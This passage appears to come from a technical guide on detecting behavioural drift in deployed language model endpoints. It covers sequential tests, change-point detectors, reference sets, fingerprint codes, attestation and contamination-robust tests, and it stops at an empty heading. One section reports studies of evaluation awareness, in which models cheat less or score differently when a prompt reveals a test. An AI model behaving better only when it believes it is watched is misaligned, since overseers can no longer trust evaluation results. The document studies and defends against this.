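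If the trusted model is still available, the tester can instead take a fresh baseline fingerprint for every comparison. The p-values are then independent, so multiplying them is valid.

Leshin and colleagues' p-values also need the add-one correction, because without it they can be zero. Every efficient formula for converting p-values to e-values turns zero into infinity, according to Wang, and multiplying by an infinite e-value raises an immediate alarm. With 1,000 shuffles and a fingerprint every four hours, an unchanged endpoint would produce a p-value of zero about once every 167 days.

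### Change-point methods

Even with fair bets, an e-process can respond slowly to a change that comes late. In the refusal example, the logarithm of wealth falls by about 0.01 per request before any change. If the endpoint changes after 1,000 requests, the test first has to recover those losses, and detection takes about 1,270 more requests instead of 300. A tester who learns to bet less before the change loses less, but has to relearn how to bet afterward.

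Change-point methods avoid this by discarding old losses. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the monitoring of deployed models as a problem of this kind. The best-known method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), updates a running total M after each observation:

M_n = L_n · max(M_{n−1}, 1)

In the classical version, L_n is the probability of the nth observation under the post-change distribution divided by its probability under the pre-change distribution. Whenever the total falls below 1, CUSUM starts again from 1.

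Unlike an e-process, CUSUM guarantees an average run length, which is the average number of observations before a false alarm if nothing changes. Its detection delay is the average number of observations between a change and the alarm. When the distributions before and after the change are both known, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay for a given average run length. But a tester rarely knows how the model will change, and choosing the alarm threshold usually requires simulations or a large sample from the unchanged model.

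Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, remove these requirements by using fair bets for L_n. An e-detector starts a new e-process at every observation and tracks either the largest, as CUSUM does, or the sum:

M_n = L_n · (M_{n−1} + 1)

If nothing has changed, each new e-process adds at most 1 to the expected sum, so whenever the tester stops, the expected sum is at most the expected number of observations. Raising an alarm when the sum reaches 1/α therefore gives an average run length of at least 1/α. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum over the maximum when both use this threshold, because the sum always detects a change at least as early. If the tester doesn't know what kind of change to expect, they can average several e-detectors that use different bets, and the average is also an e-detector.

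E-detectors can also limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, if the starting wealths of all the e-processes add up to at most 1. Shin and colleagues note that the delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. The table compares approximate average delays, in requests, for the refusal example. In the second row, the e-process for request j starts with a wealth of 1/(j(j + 1)).

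| Method | False alarms if nothing changes | Change at the start | Change after 1,000 requests | Change after 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One e-process | At most a 5% chance ever | 300 | 1,270 | 10,000 |
| New e-processes with shrinking starting wealth | At most a 5% chance ever | 370 | 1,340 | 2,130 |
| CUSUM e-detector with a threshold of 10,000 | At most one per 10,000 requests on average | 910 | 910 | 910 |

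In Li's experiments, an e-process did much better than Page–Hinkley, a method related to CUSUM. On one dataset, the e-process detected a subtle change of grader in 97% of runs and Page–Hinkley in 8%. Page–Hinkley also needed 60 unchanged runs to set its threshold. But each run had only 1,200 items and the change came after 300, so the e-process had little time to lose wealth before it. The result does not show which method is better for monitoring over years.

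### Certification and endless monitoring

An e-process suits a one-off certification, such as a regulator checking whether a deployed model still matches the approved version. The check has a clear start, so the e-process doesn't lose wealth over a long unchanged period, and the regulator can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The probability of wrongly accusing the provider stays below α however often the regulator looks. If the number of answers is fixed in advance, an ordinary test is simpler and more powerful. In either case, only an equivalence test can certify that nothing important has changed.

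An e-detector is better for monitoring with no planned end, as is CUSUM if the tester has enough data from the unchanged model to set its threshold. Both will eventually raise false alarms, so the tester has to decide how many are acceptable. Like an e-process, an e-detector needs fair bets, and reusing one reference set can invalidate its guarantee.

Making false alarms rarer adds little delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the threshold. In the refusal example with 100 requests a day, a CUSUM e-detector that allows one false alarm a month on average detects the change in about eight days. Allowing only one a year increases the delay to about ten and a half days.

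## Choosing, dating and renewing the reference set

A drift test can show that an endpoint differs from its reference set, but what the difference means depends on where the reference set came from. A tester may be able to build the reference set from the developer's published weights, an earlier sample from the same endpoint, the version an auditor certified, or the pooled answers of several providers that serve the same model.

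| Reference | What a difference shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | The endpoint does not behave like the published model as the tester runs it | Whether the endpoint changed or was always different |
| Earlier sample from the endpoint | The endpoint has changed since then | Which version is genuine, or better |
| Certified version | The audit's findings may no longer apply to what users get | Whether the new version would also pass |
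| Pooled answers of several providers | One provider differs from the others | Whether the others are right |

Published weights are the most convenient reference because the tester can generate new answers from them at any time and no provider can withdraw them. But running the weights does not reproduce the rest of the provider's configuration. A difference between the reference answers and the provider's could come from lower precision at the provider, a hidden system prompt, a different default temperature, or a formatting mistake on the tester's machine.

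For a closed model, the only option is usually to use an earlier sample from the endpoint as the reference. Comparing new outputs with that sample measures change over time, but any fault already present when the sample was collected becomes part of the reference.

An auditor who has access to a model before its release may later want to know whether the public is getting the same one. The auditor should collect the reference set during the audit, because the private access may end at release. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that auditors who can't tell whether a model has changed must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every interaction as possibly involving an uncertified system. They cite Grok, which reports in late December 2025 said could generate sexualized images of minors. Regulators in Europe and the United States took action, but it remained unclear which version had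 produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

Leshin and colleagues use pooled answers to compare providers of the same model. For each provider, they compute the distance between its answers and the pooled answers of all the others, then divide it by the median of these distances to get a ratio. About half of the providers will have a ratio above 1 even if they all serve the same configuration, so the ratio needs a significance test before it counts as evidence. The majority can also be wrong. If four of five providers serve an 8-bit version and the fifth serves the full-precision model, the fifth will stand out. If all five switch to new weights on the same day, the ratios may hardly change.

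A development team that fine-tunes its own model can also train a control version. Kaplan's original Qwen model, with reasoning on, refused 87% of harmful requests. The control, trained on correct medical advice, refused 79%, and the version trained on harmful advice refused 62%. The harmful version was therefore 25 points below the original and 16 points below the control. A company deciding whether to release the harmful version should compare it with the original, because users would experience the whole change. To measure the effect of the harmful answers in the training data, it should use the control. With only 35 questions, the 9-point gap between the original and the control could be due to chance, but with reasoning off that gap was 31 points.

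### How large the reference set should be

A larger reference set helps less than one might expect. Suppose the scores of individual answers have variance σ² both before and after, and the tester compares the average of m reference answers with the average of n new ones. The variance of the difference is

σ²/m + σ²/n

With equal samples, the variance of the difference is 2σ²/n. An unlimited reference set reduces it to σ²/n, which is only a halving. The standard error falls by 29%, so a test that could detect a change of 3 points can now detect one of 2.1 points. To detect 1.5 points, the tester also needs twice as many new answers. This helps explain why Gao and colleagues gained so little power by collecting up to 40 times as many reference answers.

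A reference set used for many comparisons should be larger than each new sample. If the tester plans K comparisons and the total number of answers is fixed, the variance of the estimated change in each comparison is smallest when the reference set is √K times the size of each new sample. For a year of weekly tests, that is about seven times. The variance is then only 14% higher than with an unlimited reference set and the same weekly samples.

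### Choosing the probes

Generic probes are the same for every endpoint. Leshin and colleagues use one fixed set of prompts for all the models they monitor. A new endpoint needs no preparation, results from different providers are comparable, and the prompts remain usable after the model changes. The drawback is that the prompts aren't chosen for their sensitivity to small changes in any particular model.

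Probes tailored to one endpoint, such as border inputs, can detect much smaller changes with fewer requests, but they can lose this sensitivity after an update. Once an update breaks the tie between a border input's possible answers, the model may keep giving the same answer through many further updates. Leshin and colleagues point out that the tester may then have to search for new border inputs and collect new reference answers. If the old and new reference sets share no questions, the tester cannot use them to measure how much the model has changed over several updates.

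Users can also take probes from their own work. A company that uses a model to answer customers might choose 200 past requests and remove personal details. An alarm on these probes concerns something the company cares about, but the probes are usually less sensitive to changes in the model because the answers are long and need a judge to score them. They also go out of date as customers ask about other things, which monitoring for data drift can reveal.

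The probes should leave room for scores to move in both directions. Kaplan recommends questions on which the model does not start at the top or bottom of the scale. When a second judge rated Kaplan's stored answers from 1 to 7, 97% of the answers the reference model gave with reasoning on received a 7, so those scores had almost no room to rise.

A tester could combine these kinds of probe by sending tailored probes every hour, generic ones every day, and the company's own tasks once a week and after every alarm. The tailored probes would detect small changes early, and the company's tasks would show whether those changes matter for its work.

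Publishing the probes lets others repeat a test, but it also lets a provider prepare for those probes. Ristea and Mavroudis propose splitting the probes into a public set and a private one that the tester rotates. If answers to the public probes stay the same while answers to the private ones change, the provider may have tuned the new configuration to the public set. The tester would also have to vary accounts, locations and patterns of use so that the provider can't tell the private probes from ordinary traffic.

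A tester who rotates private probes needs to collect reference answers for the replacements while the trusted configuration is still available. Replacing ten probes a month for a year, for example, takes 120 spare probes. Each comparison should use only probes that both samples contain, because otherwise replacing easy questions with hard ones would look like drift.

### Questions that look like tests

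A model may answer differently when it recognizes that someone is testing it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it could distort the results of any drift test whose questions look artificial.

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

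Evaluation awareness appears to be increasing in at least one company's models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes figures from automated audits in which a judge looked for signs, including in the model's internal activity, that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. The judge found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

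A small experiment shows how such a change could distort a drift test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Claude Fable a task that tempts a model to cheat by taking a shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Share of runs with cheating | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Change |
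|---|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence | 57% | 34% | −23 points |
| With the sentence | 53% | 7% | −46 points |

Probes that are clearly tests would show twice as much improvement as probes that aren't. This result is tentative because it comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice picked a sentence because it had looked revealing in earlier experiments.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations at OpenAI with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, which covered long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted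 performance in opposite directions. An update could therefore change a model's score on a probe by changing what the model infers about the probe's purpose, even if it behaves the same way in ordinary use.

If a model reacts to tests in the same way before and after an update, the reaction will not by itself create drift, but it limits what we can conclude from the results about ordinary use. Kaplan checked for such a problem after two judges rated the study's probes 6 out of 7, on average, for how much they looked like tests. Among the 30 questions about resources, answers to those that looked most like tests did not drift more than answers to the others, but the study used small models that had no reason to hide anything.

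Probes taken from real use are the most practical defense. A tester can also send the same probes with and without a sentence like peralice's, both before and after an update. If the sentence has a larger effect after the update, part of the measured drift probably comes from a change in how the model reacts to tests.

### Why a name and a date do not identify a reference

A researcher might label a reference set "gpt-4o-2024-08-06, sampled on 1 April 2026". Even a dated model name can refer to different configurations depending on the time, the user's region or the account, and outsiders cannot check which one produced the samples.

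OpenAI's system_fingerprint field was meant to help with this. It is a short code attached to an answer that, according to OpenAI's documentation, identifies the configuration that served the request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026, making 116 measurements of 100 identical requests for each of six model names. All the requests came from one US account and used the same prompt, a temperature of zero and a fixed random seed, so only the provider's side could vary.

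| Model name | Share of the most common code | Different codes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Even for the steadiest name, two requests picked at random from the survey would share a code less than 19% of the time. Recording one code with a reference set is therefore close to useless, and different codes in a later sample are normal.

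These numbers do not show that GPT-4.1's behavior changed 223 times. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code depends on, and two codes could stand for two groups of servers that give practically the same answers. Finding out whether the behavior changed would require comparing the answers.

The codes do carry some information. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 codes with the August 2024 version, which fits OpenAI's statement that the undated name pointed to that version at the time. The May and November 2024 versions shared no codes with any other name. If a code seen under only one dated name began to appear under another, a tester would have good reason to investigate. But this evidence is disappearing, because OpenAI has deprecated the field that holds the codes and left it out of its newer interface.

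### Hardware attestation

A provider could instead prove which configuration produced an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a method called attestation, which relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine.

1. The provider loads the model into the protected area and commits to the exact weights and serving configuration.
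2. The hardware issues a report that ties a signing key to that configuration.
3. The protected area signs each answer with the key.
4. The user checks the signature and compares the report with the one for the version that an auditor certified.

Any change to the committed configuration produces a different attestation report, so the user can detect it without a large sample, a statistical test or access to the weights. Attestation also detects the change when a provider has tuned the new configuration to give the old answers to known probes, a possibility that no test of the answers alone can rule out.

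The method needs the provider's cooperation, suitable hardware, considerable engineering work, and a key-management system, which does not yet exist for AI services. Users must also trust the provider to set up the protected area correctly, and the method fails if the provider controls the whole attestation system. Zero-knowledge proofs, which researchers are still developing, could let a provider prove that it used a particular model without revealing the model.

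An attestation report can cover only what the provider commits to. A filter or system prompt outside the protected area can change without affecting the report. A report also changes after a harmless software patch, and does not show whether the answers have changed. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend attestation for regulatory decisions and repeated probing for continuous monitoring.

### What to record

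Without attestation, the best way to identify a reference is to describe it in enough detail that someone else could repeat the collection. A reference record should contain:

- the provider, endpoint address, account type and region
- the model name in the request and in the response, with every configuration code that appeared
- the exact prompts, including any system prompt and earlier conversation
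- the temperature, output limit, random seed and reasoning setting
- the start and end of each collection session, with the time zone
- every answer in full, with log probabilities if the endpoint returns them
- every error, refusal, cut-off answer and repeated request
- the version of the tester's own software
- the judge or embedding model, its version and its instructions
- the results of the null tests and the smallest change that the test can detect
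- for published weights, a hash of the files (a short code computed from their contents), the numerical precision, and the serving software and hardware

Failed requests belong in the record because they can be a sign of drift. Kaplan's original Qwen model almost never used up its token limit before answering. The version trained on correct medical advice did so at least once on 30% of the probes. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded such attempts and asked again, and a later experiment suggested that this had hidden part of the drift.

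The record should give the reference set's collection period, not a single date. The survey of OpenAI's codes suggests that even a few minutes of requests can reach several configurations, so a reference set often samples a mixture of them. Collecting it over several days captures more of that mixture. Before accepting the set, the tester should compare the early sessions with the late ones, in case the model changed in between.

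### Slow drift and the rolling reference

A tester can compare each new sample with a fixed reference or with the previous sample, called a rolling reference. The choice matters most when a model changes slowly.

Suppose a provider gradually moves traffic to a new configuration, shifting another 1% of requests each week. On a set of borderline questions, the old configuration refuses 20% of the time and the new one 70%, so the endpoint's refusal rate rises by 0.5 percentage points a week. If a test detected every change of at least 3 points and nothing smaller, a comparison with the previous week would never raise an alarm, even though the rate would rise by 26 points in a year. A comparison with a fixed reference would raise an alarm after six weeks.

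A real test does not have such a sharp limit. Suppose it has an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point change at α = 0.05, and the fixed reference is the same size as each weekly sample. The table gives the chance of an alarm in each week's test.

| Week | Total change | Against the previous week | Against a fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 1 point | 8% | 15% |
| 4 | 2 points | 8% | 46% |
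| 6 | 3 points | 8% | 80% |
| 8 | 4 points | 8% | 96% |

The rolling comparison has an 8% chance of an alarm each week, compared with 5% for an unchanged model. That is about four alarms a year instead of two or three, a difference a tester could easily dismiss as noise. With a Bonferroni correction for 52 weekly tests, the fixed comparison takes about nine weeks instead of six to reach an 80% chance of an alarm.

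Rolling references are also useful because they help the tester date a sudden change and notice the next one. After a sudden update, a rolling reference raises an alarm when the change happens and then stops, whereas a fixed reference keeps raising alarms every week. Chauvin and colleagues' live monitoring compares each day with the next, so it is well suited to detecting sudden changes but could miss a slow one.

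The tester can use both without sending extra requests, because the same new answers can serve in both comparisons. The tester only has to divide the permitted false alarm rate between the two comparisons, for example by using α = 0.025 for each.

### When to renew the reference

Leshin and colleagues' system, Stability Monitor, replaces its baseline with the latest sample only when it reports a change. This catches slow drift as long as evidence keeps accumulating, and it avoids repeated alarms about the same change. But a sample taken in the middle of a gradual rollout makes a poor baseline, because it contains answers from both the old and new configurations, and the finished rollout will look like another change.

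Automatic renewal also makes it easy to lose track of the total change. Suppose a company tolerates a 5-point change in the refusal rate, and five updates each raise the rate by 4 points. Each update passes when the company compares it with the one before, but together they raise the rate by 20 points, which only a comparison with the original reference would show.

After an alarm, a tester should renew the reference only if they have investigated the change and decided to accept the new behavior. Renewal also makes sense when the tester's own application changes, for example to a different system prompt. In either case, the tester should wait until the endpoint is stable, collect the new reference set over several days, and run null tests on it. If the old configuration is still available, the tester can measure the difference cleanly by collecting fresh answers from the old and new configurations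 at the same time.

The old reference set should stay in storage. For example, after OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, a reference set from before 24 April 2025 could have shown that the model's answers again resembled the old ones. Intermediate samples are also worth keeping. If a sensitive test raises an alarm in June, comparing the stored samples from April and May with the original reference can show roughly when the change began.

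### When the reference model is retired

Providers eventually withdraw old models. The tester then still has the stored answers but cannot ask the reference model anything new. If users discover in August that the current model is giving bad advice about mortgages, the tester cannot check whether the retired model did the same unless the reference set included mortgage questions. The same limit applies to how the old model behaved with reasoning off or in the middle of a long conversation.

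Retiring the reference model also weakens the statistics. Several methods for repeated testing need fresh reference answers for each comparison, so the tester now has to divide a fixed stock among all future tests. The tester can also no longer rule out a fault in their own software by rerunning the reference model and checking that it still matches its stored answers.

A tester who knows when the model will be retired should collect more data before then than the current tests require, including answers to private probes held in reserve and to questions outside the usual topics. If the model's weights are published, the tester can avoid most of the losses from retirement by keeping the weights along with the software and settings needed to run them.

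### When the judge or embedding model changes

Behavior scores depend on the judge that assigns them, so a change of judge can look like drift. Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a set of medical questions are harmful in both January and June. January's judge recognizes 77% of harmful answers, as Kaplan's classifier did, so the measured rate is 30.8%. By June the tester has switched to a judge that recognizes 95%, and the measured rate is 38%. The apparent rise of about 7 points comes entirely from the change of judge.

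Kaplan argues that a judge does not have to be more capable than the model it scores, but that the tester has to score the old and new answers with the same version of the judge. When a better judge becomes available, the tester can rescore the whole reference set, but only if it contains the full answers and not just their scores. Kaplan kept every reply for this purpose and later rescored many of them with the 1-to-7 judge. The new scores also showed no drift at 75% harmful advice with reasoning on, and a large drift with reasoning off.

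A judge behind a commercial endpoint can drift while its name stays the same. The tester can check for this by keeping a fixed set of answers and having the judge score them again at each test. Kaplan's classifier gave the same label to 98.5% of 600 replies when it scored them twice, so about nine labels changed by chance. If a later run changed 30 labels, the judge would likely have drifted. Choosing a judge with published weights reduces this risk, because the tester can keep running the same version.

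Embedding models cause the same problem in a more extreme form. An embedding can be compared meaningfully only with other embeddings from the same model. If a new version turned every vector by 90 degrees, distances within each month's answers would stay the same, but distances between the January and June answers would change. The energy distance between the two months would then be large even if the texts were identical. A tester who had stored only the vectors would lose the reference set once the old embedding model disappeared, because there would be no texts to embed again with the new one.

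## When the reference itself is contaminated

A tester can document a reference set in full and still have collected the wrong thing. This can happen in four ways:

- Some of the stored outputs came from another configuration, for example because an update had already begun to roll out.
- The trusted model already had the fault that the tester later wants to find.
- The developer knew the probes, or the probes had entered the model's training data.
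- The judge overlooks the same kind of fault before and after a change.

Statistics can partly correct for stray outputs. The other three problems require information from outside the comparison.

### Outputs from the changed model

Suppose a share e of the reference set already comes from the changed configuration. If μ_P is the average feature vector of the trusted model's answers and μ_Q that of the changed model's, the reference set's average is (1 − e)μ_P + eμ_Q. Its difference from the new answers is

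(1 − e)μ_P + eμ_Q − μ_Q = (1 − e)(μ_P − μ_Q)

The unsquared MMD is therefore multiplied by 1 − e. The test's signal-to-noise ratio is roughly proportional to the sample size times the squared MMD, so the tester needs about 1/(1 − e)² times as many answers. For e = 0.2, that is 1.56 times as many, which most testers could collect.

A partial change in the new traffic increases the required sample far more. If the reference set is clean but only a share s of the new answers comes from the changed configuration, the difference is s(μ_P − μ_Q) and the sample needed grows by a factor of 1/s², or about 39 for s = 0.16. If a share e of the reference also comes from the changed configuration, the difference is proportional to s − e. The table applies this to a trusted configuration that refuses 20% of requests and a changed one that refuses 30%, with 80% power at α = 0.05.

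| Changed answers in the reference set | Changed answers in the new sample | Refusal rates compared | Answers needed from each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 20% and 30% | 290 |
| 20% | 100% | 22% and 30% | 470 |
| 0% | 16% | 20% and 21.6% | 10,100 |
| 8% | 16% | 20.8% and 21.6% | 40,900 |
| 16% | 16% | 21.6% and 21.6% | No number is enough |

The increases differ slightly from 1.56 and 39 because the variance of a refusal rate depends on the rate. Contamination of 8% would hardly change the sample needed if the provider had switched all its traffic, but it quadruples the sample needed to detect a 16% switch. If the provider later withdraws the changed configuration, the repair will show up as drift in a large enough test against the contaminated reference.

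The calculation assumes that the contaminated outputs are a random sample of the changed model's outputs. They are not if the rollout starts in one region or with one kind of request. Nafshi and Makar (2023), in *Partial identification of kernel based two sample tests with mismeasured data*, study a similar problem, in which an unknown part of one sample ends up in the other. In their example, a genetic comparison of heart attack patients with healthy people, some of the "healthy" group have had undiagnosed heart attacks. These people are more often women, so the errors are not random. A tester who has the date of an update slightly wrong makes the same kind of error by filing some new answers with the old ones.

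Nafshi and Makar calculate the largest and smallest values the true MMD could have, instead of estimating it. To apply the same idea to refusal rates, suppose 22 of 100 reference answers and 30 of 100 new ones are refusals, and five of the reference answers really belong with the new ones. If all five are refusals, moving them gives rates of 17.9% and 33.3%, a difference of 15.4 points. If none are, the rates are 23.2% and 28.6%, a difference of 5.4 points. The change in these samples therefore lies between 5.4 and 15.4 points, before allowing for sampling error. If 20 answers are misfiled, the range runs from zero to 39 points, which is so wide that it is almost uninformative.

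For whole texts, the method scores each reference answer by how much more it resembles the new sample than the reference set. Moving the highest-scoring answers gives the upper bound, and moving the lowest-scoring ones gives the lower bound. The tester has to know what share of the reference answers is misfiled or estimate it from other data, such as the provider's account of when a rollout began.

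### Outputs from somewhere else

Reference sets can also contain outputs from neither the old nor the new configuration. A provider might send some requests to a backup model during an outage, or the tester's software might save error messages as answers. The statistician Peter Huber's contamination model, from the 1960s, covers all such cases. It describes the data as draws from

(1 − e)P + eG

where P is the distribution of interest and G can be any distribution at all. With Q for the endpoint's current distribution, the difference that a test measures is

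(μ_Q − μ_P) − e(μ_G − μ_P)

If G is the changed model's distribution Q, this reduces to the dilution above. If the endpoint has not changed, the first term is zero but the second remains, so the contamination causes false alarms. Suppose an unchanged model refuses 20% of requests, but 5% of the reference set consists of error messages that a classifier counts as refusals. The reference rate is then 24%. A test at α = 0.05 will raise a false alarm about 16% of the time with 200 answers from each period and about 86% of the time with 2,000, so collecting more data makes the problem worse. The same error messages can also hide a real change, because a rise in refusals from 20% to 24% would match the contaminated reference rate.

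A few strange outputs can distort a test that uses probabilities even more. Suppose a tester knows both the trusted and the changed distributions. The standard test divides each answer's probability under the changed distribution by its probability under the trusted one, then multiplies these ratios together. If 99 ordinary answers each have a ratio of 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, which is strong evidence that nothing has changed. A garbled hundredth answer with a ratio of one million raises the product to about 30 and reverses the result. Huber proved that the best solution is to clip the ratios. With a ceiling of 10 on each ratio, the product is about 0.0003.

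The right ceiling and floor depend on e, but Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, point out that nobody can estimate e when G is unspecified. They analyze a test that doesn't require e. The tester takes the set of answers that are more probable under the trusted distribution than under the changed one, and checks which distribution gives the set a probability closer to its observed share of answers. With n answers, changing one moves the share by at most 1/n. The test works if the total variation distance between the two distributions is greater than 2e. By their formula, if the distance is 0.3, 98 answers are enough to guarantee that the two error rates add up to at most 5% without contamination, and 220 are enough if e is 0.05. But most drift testers have only samples, so they can't calculate which answers belong in the set.

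Guessing the contamination level e is risky. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, prove that very small amounts of contamination do not change how the required sample grows. For larger amounts, they construct distributions for which slightly underestimating e makes Huber's clipped test fail completely, and slightly overestimating it greatly increases the sample needed. A test designed for 5% contamination is therefore not guaranteed to work at 5.5%. These are worst cases built from three possible outcomes, and nobody has shown that language model outputs behave this way.

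### A kernel test with a safety margin

Kernel tests are vulnerable to contamination too, as Liu and Briol (2024) show for tests that compare one sample with a specified model. They propose testing whether the data could come from a slightly perturbed version of the model.

*Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption* (Schrab and Kim, 2024) solves the two-sample version under a harsher assumption than Huber's. An adversary may look at the data, choose up to r answers from the two samples combined, and replace them with anything.

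1. Choose r, the largest number of corrupted answers to allow for.
2. Compute the MMD, without the square, and find the usual threshold by shuffling the labels.
3. Calculate Δ = √(2K)/n, where K is the largest value the kernel can take and n is the size of the smaller sample. Replacing one answer cannot change the MMD by more than Δ.
4. Report a change only if the MMD exceeds the threshold by more than 2rΔ.

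The factor of 2 is there because corrupted answers can raise the observed MMD by rΔ and also lower the threshold by rΔ. With this margin, the false alarm rate stays at or below α for any sample size, whatever the adversary does.

For a Gaussian kernel, K is 1. If r is 5% of n, the margin is 2 × 0.05 × √2, or about 0.14, however many answers the tester collects. This is a tenth of the MMD's full range, since the MMD can never exceed √2. The margin makes the test less powerful. In the earlier example, an update raises one of 16 independent numbers by one standard deviation, and an ordinary test detects it 80% of the time with just under 40 answers from each period. With the median bandwidth, the update's MMD is about 0.134, which is below the margin, so the robust test will miss the update no matter how much clean data the tester collects. If the tester allows for a single corrupted answer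 instead of 5%, the test can detect the update again, but it needs roughly 85 answers from each period. With 1,600 numbers instead of 16, the MMD is only 0.014, which is half the margin for 1% corruption.

Schrab and Kim prove that no test can do much better against such an adversary, and that making the test robust sacrifices little power if r grows no faster than about √n. Corrupting a fixed percentage of the data breaks that condition. In their experiments, the ordinary MMD test rejected every time once they had corrupted some of the data, while the robust test kept its false alarm rate below 5%. The robust test could still detect a difference between two samples of 2,000 points while allowing for 800 corrupted ones. But the replacement points in that experiment averaged 1,000 in every coordinate, while the originals averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and updates to language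 models rarely cause such an obvious change.

The margin also helps only with stray outputs, where it prevents false alarms. If the reference set contains answers from the changed model, the signal has already shrunk, and the margin raises the threshold it must exceed. Schrab and Kim acknowledge that their test is often too cautious and suggest adapting it to milder assumptions such as Huber's. For now, the test makes most sense when falsely accusing a provider would be harmful and only a large change would justify an accusation. In routine monitoring, finding and removing the bad outputs is usually better.

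### Cleaning the baseline

Factories face the same problem when they set up control charts. A control chart plots the average of each small sample of products and raises an alarm when the average falls outside limits calculated from baseline data. Engineers call the study of the baseline Phase I and the later monitoring Phase II. *An Overview of Phase I Analysis for Process Improvement and Monitoring* (Jones-Farmer, Woodall and colleagues, 2014) quotes Walter Shewhart, who invented the charts, as writing in 1939 that choosing the baseline sample was "the most difficult job of all".

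Schoonhoven and Does (2013), in *A robust Xbar control chart*, simulated the effects of a contaminated baseline. Their baseline had 50 samples of five measurements each. In one version, each measurement had a 5% chance of coming from a much wider distribution with the same average. In another, five of the 50 samples came entirely from the wider distribution. The table gives the average number of new samples before the chart detected a shift in the process.

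| Baseline | Size of shift | Standard method | With screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 standard deviation | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| 5% scattered outliers | 1 standard deviation | 20.2 | 6.7 |
| Five bad samples out of 50 | 1 standard deviation | 32.8 | 6.6 |
| Clean | 0.5 standard deviations | 44.9 | 48.4 |
| 5% scattered outliers | 0.5 standard deviations | 441 | 70.8 |

Outliers in the reference make the process look more variable than it is, so the control limits are too wide. With scattered outliers, false alarms fall from 0.27% of samples to 0.04%, which could easily make the chart seem to work well. Someone who sets a cut-off for drift from null tests can make the same error if the model changed briefly during the period those tests cover.

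Schoonhoven and Does screen the baseline in two stages. They first estimate the normal spread within a sample by a method that ignores extreme values, and discard any sample whose spread is far outside the normal range. They then discard individual measurements more than three standard deviations from the center of their sample, and calculate the final limits from what remains. On a clean baseline, this screening does almost no harm.

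Only part of this carries over to model outputs. Screening individual answers can catch error messages, but a refusal from the changed model looks just like one from the old model, so the tester has to compare whole sessions. Suppose the baseline has ten sessions of 100 answers each, and the model refused 20% of requests in eight of them and 60% in two. Each high session is about seven standard errors above the rest, while each of the others is about two below, because the high sessions raise the overall average. At the usual cut-off of 1.96 standard errors, the tester might discard good sessions. A Bonferroni cut-off for ten comparisons, 2.8 standard errors, flags only the two high ones.

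Jones-Farmer and colleagues warn against deleting such data automatically. Unusual points may be normal variation that the tester's assumptions don't cover, and removing them would make the limits too narrow. Standard practice is to look for a cause, delete the points only after finding and removing it, then recalculate the limits and repeat. For an endpoint, evidence of a cause might be an outage notice or an unfamiliar configuration code. If the tester finds no cause, it is safer to assume that the endpoint varies that much.

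Jones-Farmer and colleagues consider it a mistake to pool baseline data if the baseline shifts to a new level and stays there. The tester should split the baseline at the change and decide which part to trust. Jones-Farmer and colleagues also discuss charts that skip Phase I and update their baseline as new data arrive. An early shift can badly distort such a chart's baseline, and one remedy is to run the chart a second time, backward from the latest observation. A tester with a rolling reference could do the same with stored samples.

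### A fault that both samples share

A drift test checks whether P and Q differ. If the trusted model already gave dangerous advice and the endpoint gives it just as often, they do not differ, and the test should not raise an alarm. A better statistic or a larger sample would not reveal the problem. After the GPT-4o rollback, for instance, no drift test could have shown whether the earlier version had also flattered its users too much.

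Detecting a fault that the model shares with the reference requires an absolute test, which compares the model with a standard that does not come from the reference, such as an answer key, a written policy or a limit on how often something may happen. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 12% of a set of medical questions both before and after an update, and the tester has set a limit of 5%. In a sample of 200 answers, about 24 will be harmful. If the true rate were 5%, a count that high would occur less than once in 5,000 samples. The absolute test therefore detects the fault easily, even though there is no change for a drift test to detect.

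Control charts have the same limitation, because a machine can consistently make parts of the wrong size. In Phase I, engineers therefore often check whether the process can meet its specification as well as whether it is stable. The equivalent for a language model is to run absolute tests on the reference set before accepting it.

Absolute tests cannot replace drift tests, because they cover only faults that somebody has defined. OpenAI, for example, had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, but a comparison of whole texts might have shown that the style of the answers had changed. When a provider repairs an old fault, the drift test raises an alarm even though the absolute score improves.

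### Probes that the developer knows

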